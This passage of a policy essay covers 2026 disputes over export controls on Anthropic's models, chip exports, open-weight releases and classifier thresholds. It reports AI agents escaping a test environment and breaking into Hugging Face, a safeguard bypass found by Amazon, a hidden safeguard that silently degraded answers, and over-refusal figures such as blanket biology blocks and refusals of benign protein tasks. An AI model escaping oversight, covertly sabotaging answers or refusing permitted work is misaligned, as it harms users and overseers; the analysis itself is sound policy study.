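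The government had a serious case. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and one of its main investors was now reporting a way to get some of those abilities from the public version. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If a hostile service might be copying the method that weekend, waiting for a full study could have been a bigger mistake than acting without one.

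Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had found a few minor flaws, all previously known. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

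Anthropic later tested the technique on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, and in the company's own tests every other model could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The government has published no analysis that would let outsiders check its researchers' assessment.

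Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its competitors could still sell their best models. It had gained attention by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company which keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic could therefore object to the procedure but hardly to the power itself. A law that applied to every developer would also suit Anthropic better than an order that applied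 only to it.

### How the models came back

Lutnick partly restored access on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, and that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The list had more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, only to government-approved partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the repeated reversals and noted that every trusted organisation was American.

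The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a large amount of computing power for government research. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In the same article, Isaac Harris of the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute asked how Washington would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards, a question closely tied to the dispute over open weights that July.

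A power created to stop the spread of a capability had let one cabinet member cut off a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people, and then choose which organisations could have its stronger version back. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that the order had needed no review by other departments. He insisted that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. He also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the president's officially voluntary framework for sharing models before release.

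An earlier dispute makes this more worrying. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to give way, the government told federal agencies to stop using its models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. No one has shown that the June order was a punishment for that refusal, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the order was a private letter with no published evidence.

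The power did meet resistance. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts called for the order to be withdrawn, and House members from both parties demanded to know what distinguished these models from others. A legal technology company sued on June 23. This pressure may have helped shorten the shutdown, though the agreement with Anthropic probably mattered more. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published its framework for new models in October, so it was unclear even what the framework would cover.

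### Chip exports from 2025 to 2026

American controls on AI chips have changed more often than almost any other AI policy. They began in October 2022 with limits on sales to China. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended limits to most of the world. The United States and 18 allies would face few restrictions. About 20 countries under arms embargoes would stay largely cut off, and the rest could buy only a limited amount of computing power. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

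The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, and said it had "stifled American innovation". Policy on chip sales to China tightened and then loosened the same year. In April the Commerce Department told the chipmaker Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, though the chip had been designed to comply with earlier limits. In July the government said it would grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

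When the government then barred all foreigners from Fable, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he had no words for a policy of selling advanced chips to China while denying the best models to Britain. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a chip and a finished hacking tool carry different risks, but officials never explained how they fit together.

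The dispute then turned to enforcement. In July 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced that Senator Elizabeth Warren was using a legal power to demand information on what she called a failure to enforce the controls on China. The export bureau had not added any organisation to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, although it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

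On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chip exports again. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule adds restrictions on exports to data centres in countries under arms embargoes, and is meant to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The department issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual notice and public comment.

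Officials both tightened and loosened the controls within two years, but the controls are not a two-sided rule, because officials used different means in each direction. They tightened mostly with interim final rules and private letters, and loosened by withdrawing a rule and making deals that gave the government a share of Nvidia's revenue. Just Security notes that the department has used private letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. Officials also did not state in advance what evidence would justify the next change. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they were responding to new evidence about risk, to Nvidia's lobbying, or to trade talks with China.

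### When the fear proves wrong

The main measures all do some good if their supporters are right about which danger is larger, but they differ more in the harm they leave if their supporters are wrong.

Licensing advanced models would give the government a regular way to do what Lutnick did by letter. It can limit proliferation by stopping a dangerous release by any company the law reaches, though not a foreign release or a theft. Licensing would be harmful if concentration of power is the larger danger, because it leaves a small group of approved companies and an office that can reward its friends. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights needs free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

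If a licensing office's failure to decide counts as refusal, as it has in American drug approval since 1962, officials can keep a company out without giving a reason that a court could examine. If it counts as approval, as it did for drugs before then, an overworked office may let a dangerous model through. A short deadline that officials could extend once, for published reasons, would reduce both problems.

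Merging AI companies into a single national project is the hardest measure to undo. If proliferation is the larger danger, the merger leaves fewer places to steal from, although one successful theft could then expose everything the West had. If concentration of power is the larger danger, the country will have put its best researchers, chips and models under one management and removed the companies that might have resisted it. But if the companies stay separate and the fear of concentration proves wrong, several of them will still be racing, each with weights to steal.

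Chip controls are easier to enforce than controls on model access. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and inspectors can track a chip by its serial number. If the fear of proliferation turns out to be wrong, the controls will have left other countries with less computing power and more dependent on Washington. They will also have encouraged China to build a chip industry that will outlast them. If officials loosen the controls and misuse proves the larger danger, they can't recall the chips already sold. Selling chips is a less lasting mistake than publishing a model, because chips age, but the models trained on them in the meantime may last.

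Antitrust law counters concentration by blocking mergers or breaking up companies that have abused their dominance. But it is slow. The US government sued AT&T in 1974 and the break-up took effect ten years later, a delay that would be far too long in AI. If proliferation turns out to be the larger danger, a break-up will have created more developers with dangerous models, each with less money for security and more reason to hurry. Competitors might also avoid sharing safety information for fear of a lawsuit. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and courts should be able to distinguish this kind of cooperation from a cartel. Requiring a dominant company to sell access on equal terms would avoid creating more copies of the model weights, but it would leave the company in control of them.

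Checks on how the government uses AI include warrants for AI surveillance, records that officials can't erase, inspectors who report to the legislature, and a ban on systems that obey one official regardless of the law. They do nothing to stop proliferation. If the fear of concentrated power was wrong, they would mostly cause delay, which could still be serious during a fast cyberattack. It also matters who imposes them. When Anthropic tried to write limits on surveillance into a contract, a private company was deciding what the army could do, and people who fear corporate power could reasonably object to that. A statute would avoid this problem, but it would need inspectors with technical skills that governments often lack. A government strong enough to ignore the courts could also ignore the inspectors.

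## Open weights against closed weights

A developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall published weights, so waiting has option value. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that a developer who publishes weights loses the chance to improve the safeguards as people find weaknesses in them.

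Delaying open release can have lasting effects too. A hospital that builds its systems around one company's closed model will find it harder each year to switch. Developers of open models may lose so many customers and staff that none can publish a useful model once a government permits it. This damage builds slowly, so a government has time to notice it, but it seldom produces a single event that forces a decision. The withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 was an exception. Its customers lost access overnight, whereas a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the model.

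### The dispute of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) called the largest open-weight language model available. Moonshot first offered K3 only as a hosted service. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the company published the model's weights, 2.8 trillion numbers, on July 27. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models.

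Technology companies answered with Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. Google and OpenAI joined a day or two later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories on August 2, and a later version lists about 270. The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws one company would miss. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

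Dario Amodei replied in a July 27 statement on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted to keep advanced chips from China, act against "industrial-scale distillation", and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

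Both documents reject a categorical ban on open weights and say that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. They also both want targeted measures against the unlawful extraction of a closed model's abilities, though they would probably draw the line in different places. The letter stresses that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, while Amodei stresses that Chinese companies use it on a huge scale to make up for their shortage of chips.

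The letter and Amodei disagree on the factual question of whether broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. The letter says it does, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants each model tested before release to settle the matter. The letter prefers protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but nobody can recall a published model after a harm has been demonstrated.

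Both sides would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run them on, and many smaller signatories build products on free weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors even without a ban. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business.

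OpenAI's position is harder to explain by its interests. It signed the letter even though it mainly sells closed models, but it has also warned policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on August 17 that open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

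### Who gains more from access

Evidence from cybersecurity supports both answers. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the leading American models declined to help investigate, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai also says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. But the same article mentions that researchers had just found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

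In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI answers that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, but many organisations install it late.

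Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment that shows why the delay matters. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software such as the Firefox browser, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and attackers can use it to locate the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's newer open model, GLM-5.3, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws sooner therefore helps defenders only if they also get the fixes to users sooner.

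In Amodei's best example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. The letter discusses security mainly in terms of hacking and contains no answer to this. The two sides are partly arguing about different dangers, and a rule could reasonably be stricter about biological skills than about hacking.

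### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. Publishing a model that repeats the contents of a textbook adds almost none, even if its answers look alarming. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk. An analyst describes a specific threat, asks what attackers can already do with existing tools and how well existing defences hold, and only then looks for evidence of what an open model changes.

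The most direct way to measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task is an uplift trial. One group of people uses the model, another uses only the tools they already had, and researchers compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for the task. These trials are slow, so governments mostly compare models' scores on the same tests.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was released four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. It compared K3 with GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought had probably been the best open model for hacking when it came out. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. In a separate test on 41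 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

K3 gave attackers a real improvement over GLM-5.2 but was weak compared with the best closed models. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker cannot do. The marginal risk of K3 therefore depends partly on how well those safeguards work.

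If a regulator judges each release only against the last one, small increases can also add up to a large one. Suppose four successive open models complete 11, 17, 23 and 29 steps of the simulated attack. Each developer can truthfully say its model adds at most six steps, but together the models take attackers from a third of the way through the attack to nearly the end. The regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years earlier.

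Marginal risk can equally justify loosening a rule, for instance when an equally capable model is already public.

### How far open models trail

The lag between open and closed models indicates how long a new ability is likely to stay with a few companies. In the newest estimate for hacking, Epoch AI reported on October 16, 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its index of cyber skills, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, after an estimate of about three months the previous October.

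These figures use different tests and do not show a steady trend. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. For example, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, yet Epoch's broader index placed GLM-5.3 half a year behind. AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will soon match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

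The estimates generally start from a closed model's release, so they leave out any months in which only its developer had it. The lag that matters to people who fear concentration is therefore longer than estimated.

### Safeguards after publication

The developer of an open model cannot make everyone who runs a copy keep a classifier attached to it, and users can train away the model's own refusals. AISI's testers often did not need to remove refusals through training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they simply asked again. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

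Low prices make repeated attempts easy. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with two older versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of these models, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Some protection may survive the publication of a model's weights. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), although it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering will probably work less well against hacking, because ordinary programming requires much of the same knowledge.

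### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to monitor the models rather than restrict them, and to keep the ability to act on the evidence it collected. This advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, none of which could have completed an attack like the one in the K3 test.

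The government has since done much of the monitoring, through CAISI, but has not announced what result would make it act. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 did not restrict published weights, and the Trump administration's AI plan that July encouraged open models. On August 4, 2026, three weeks after K3 appeared, the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government testing of models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would be exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, and open ones might come under review later if their abilities increased sharply.

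The government would therefore test models that their developers can still withdraw, but not models that nobody can withdraw. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a "terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

### A ban

A ban could stop American developers from publishing weights, or stop American companies from using foreign ones. If misuse is the larger danger, a ban on publishing would keep the strongest American models from attackers, but they could still download Chinese ones. A ban on using Chinese models would not affect criminals. Just Security argues that shutting down open development in the United States would probably not slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models.

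If concentration is the larger danger, either ban would strengthen the closed developers and hurt the people best placed to check them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Congress could repeal a ban quickly, but repeal would not bring back companies that had shut down or researchers who had moved to closed laboratories.

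The case for a ban would be stronger if American open models were far ahead of all others, or if China agreed to the same limit. Neither is true now. The administration has considered milder measures. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make American companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, say so on their websites. Officials could easily drop such a rule if it proved mistaken, but it would reduce dependence on China, not the misuse of models.

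### What export controls can still reach

American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public, and covering it would not undo its release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Officials can restrict weights before a developer publishes them, the chips used to train the next model, and perhaps access to closed models that others might distil. The chip controls and the June order against Anthropic both applied at such points.

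The government could also put a Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had not done so by mid-October, while Anthropic had added technical defences against distillation. Blacklisting Moonshot might make its next model more expensive to build, but it would not remove K3 from computers that already have it.

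Controls on the release of open models would make developers verify everyone who downloads the weights. According to an article in Just Security, this would destroy open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. If concentration proved the larger danger, the government would have removed an alternative to the big suppliers without stopping many attackers.

### Free release

If concentration of power is the larger danger, releasing a model's weights freely gives people a model that no company or government can take away. But the largest models need expensive hardware, which limits how evenly release spreads power. Even at half a byte per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users will rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor them or cut them off, although they can move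 to another host.

More people can run smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card typically matched the best closed models from no more than a year earlier. Such models protect people against losing a supplier, though not against an AI-enabled coup.

If misuse proves the larger danger, a government can end free release only for future models. Free release also never requires anyone to examine a model, so the first clear evidence of danger may be an attack.

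### The same tests for open and closed models

Amodei's proposal would replace the general argument about openness with a decision about each model. Testers would have to examine each model in the form an attacker would encounter. For a closed model, they would try to get around the safeguards and check how well the company protects the weights from theft. For an open model, they would remove the refusals and train the model further on dangerous tasks. The same weights could then get different results depending on whether they are open or closed, even under the same standard of acceptable risk. Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, which is a reason to test such protections rather than assume they work.

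The assessment of K3 shows that governments can test a model between its launch and the publication of its weights. The British and American testers needed only a week. But they used few tests, called the results preliminary, and had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it would suffer from them too.

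The timing of safety tests matters more for open models. Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. The developer of a closed model could respond to a bad result by fixing or withdrawing the model. Once a model's weights are published, a bad result could only warn defenders, so the test before publication matters most.

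If concentration is the larger danger, compulsory tests could shut out smaller developers, because large companies may help design the tests and be the only ones able to afford them. Sacks and other critics call this regulatory capture. Amodei would exempt less capable models, which would protect most start-ups and universities but not a small company that builds a very strong model. Public funding for the tests and a deadline for the result would help. A developer whose model fails should also be able to apply again once defences have improved, or some models will never be released.

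On paper, the European Union's AI Act already treats powerful open and closed models alike. It excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, though they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. A model loses the main exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training the model took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

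Capable open models can fall below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but someone has to notice the model first. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but such an order has little effect once the weights are public.

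### Giving defenders time first

Delayed release is meant to give people time to prepare for an ability that will eventually spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner would rather use this time to build defences than rely on a permanent restriction, which falling training costs would undermine. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

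In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners would use the model under controlled conditions in the meantime. Two weeks is long enough to find many flaws, but too short to get most users to install the patches.

A rule that delays the release of open models has to require a longer wait as their lag behind closed models shrinks. Suppose defenders get access to a new ability as soon as a closed model has it, and need nine months with it before criminals do. If open models trail by seven months, their developers need to wait another two months before release. They need to wait five months if the lag falls to four, and the full nine if it disappears. A law that fixed the delay at two months would give defenders less time than they need as the lag shrank.

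Longer delays are also harder to maintain, because the buffer ends as soon as any developer publishes a comparable model. If American companies wait five months and a Chinese company waits two weeks, defenders get two weeks, and the American companies lose users without giving defenders any more time. A rule should therefore end a model's delay early once an equally capable model is public.

If open developers ever reach a dangerous ability first, delaying release will concentrate power, because the developer will have to choose who gets early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Z.ai did on a smaller scale. A maximum delay would prevent early access from becoming a permanent privilege, and a public body could choose the early users by published criteria. Within that maximum, the length of the delay could depend on defenders' progress, such as the share of serious flaws they have repaired,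 rather than a fixed number of weeks. The developer's rivals would then have a reason to report slow progress, so someone independent would have to measure it.

Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or if defences prove hard to build. The buffer is most likely to be too short in biology. A few months could help a software company repair its code, but could not give a country enough time to develop a new vaccine and build the factories to make it. The developer of a model that could help someone start a pandemic would have to remove that ability before publishing the weights, or keep them closed until the defences existed.

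## Refusing too much against allowing misuse

A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can decide how the model responds to each user's request, and it needs a rule for doubtful cases. For example, a question about how a virus enters human cells usually comes from a student or a laboratory, but very occasionally it could come from someone planning an attack.

### Where to set the line

A safety classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage classifier for detecting hacking. A probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes as it processes a request. The probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

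A developer has to estimate how common dangerous requests are before it can convert a classifier's raw score into a probability. Suppose half the examples used to train a classifier are dangerous, and so are nine in ten of the examples that score 0.9. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is dangerous, a real request with that score has about a 0.09% chance of being dangerous.

Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, C_FP the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, and C_FN the cost of missing a dangerous one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is better when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as:

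p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If allowing a dangerous request does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the rule blocks any request whose chance of being dangerous is above 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.01. A request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous is blocked under the first threshold and allowed under the second. People who fear misuse and people who fear over-refusal can therefore use the same rule and argue about one ratio. If the larger danger changes, they can change the ratio without replacing the rule.

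The ratio also determines whether a large number of wrong blocks is acceptable. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. At a ratio of 10,000, it prevents 950,000 units of harm and causes 9,999, so it is well worth using. At a ratio of 100, it prevents only 9,500 units and still causes 9,999, so having no classifier would be slightly better. The developer would do better still to keep the classifier and block only the requests with higher scores.

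Sending a flagged request to a weaker model, as Fable does, harms a wrongly blocked user less than refusing the request. Suppose misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If this fallback does a fifth as much harm as a refusal, the probability of misuse that justifies blocking drops from 0.0001 to 0.00002. A developer with a good fallback should therefore block more requests. But the fallback is no better than a refusal for a scientist whose problem the weaker model can't solve.

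The formula treats each request separately, but an attacker can keep trying. If the classifier independently catches 95% of attempts, someone who makes 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Misuse can also be hard to detect from a single request. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and purpose, and how one biology request can look perfectly legitimate. Developers therefore also watch accounts over time, which reduces users' privacy somewhat. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It later announced a system that would store business customers' data on infrastructure those customers control.

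### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic blocked many requests that it considered probably harmless, to be more confident of catching the dangerous ones. It calls these blocked requests a "safety margin", and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic published four classes of cybersecurity request. It prohibits uses such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes breaking into a client's systems to test them. "Low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is mostly harmless, but the classifier blocks a large share of it as a safety margin. The classifier isn't meant to block benign work such as debugging, though it sometimes does.

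The line for biology was much cruder. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It cited captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, to show how closely dangerous and useful work can resemble each other. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The broad filter was clearly better for programmers than that delay. Biologists gained little from the early release, but they could keep using the older models.

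Security workers complained at once. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, told SC Media that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" if they were loosely related to hacking. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that a request to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

Anthropic had said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The complaints are consistent with this, because users whose daily work falls in a restricted field could trigger them more often than the average user. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of AI systems on 89 programming tasks, found at least one fallback in 27.6% of Fable 5's 801 trials. Anthropic's figure for the same tasks was 20.9%.

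One safeguard weakened Fable's answers to some requests about developing frontier AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. (The launch announcement described the separate filter for distillation as visible.) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried.

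Anthropic apologised within two days and made the safeguard visible. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and wrongly block fewer requests (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). That may be true, but each hidden error does more harm, because a researcher who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor may build on it, and can't complain or switch to another model. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting such requests altogether.

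### How the line moved

In the first change, Anthropic trained a stricter hacking classifier to end the June export controls. On August 6, it loosened the biology safeguards. It had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now interpret a patient's laboratory results, for example, but it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills.

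Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with looser rules on hacking. It could search source code, the text that programmers write, for security flaws, but its safeguards still blocked the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards.

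These figures don't show how much more accurate the classifiers became. Part of the 60% came from Anthropic permitting a class of requests it had previously blocked on purpose. The company has also described the 85% in two ways, first as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks and later as a fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither percentage measures the share of harmless requests that the system still blocks. The system card shows that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful hacking requests. That is useful evidence about how often they miss harmful requests, but real attackers may try things that aren't in the collection.

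In less than three months, Anthropic tightened its safeguards after the government had shut the model down and loosened them after customers complained. It never said what evidence would justify another change, so users could not plan for one.

### Refusals across laboratories

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models a month before Fable 5 came out. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen such as tuberculosis, or a toxin or an agent under special legal controls. They sent each prompt to every model five times. The table shows the refusal rates for the least and most dangerous targets.

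| Model | Ordinary human protein | Toxin or controlled agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

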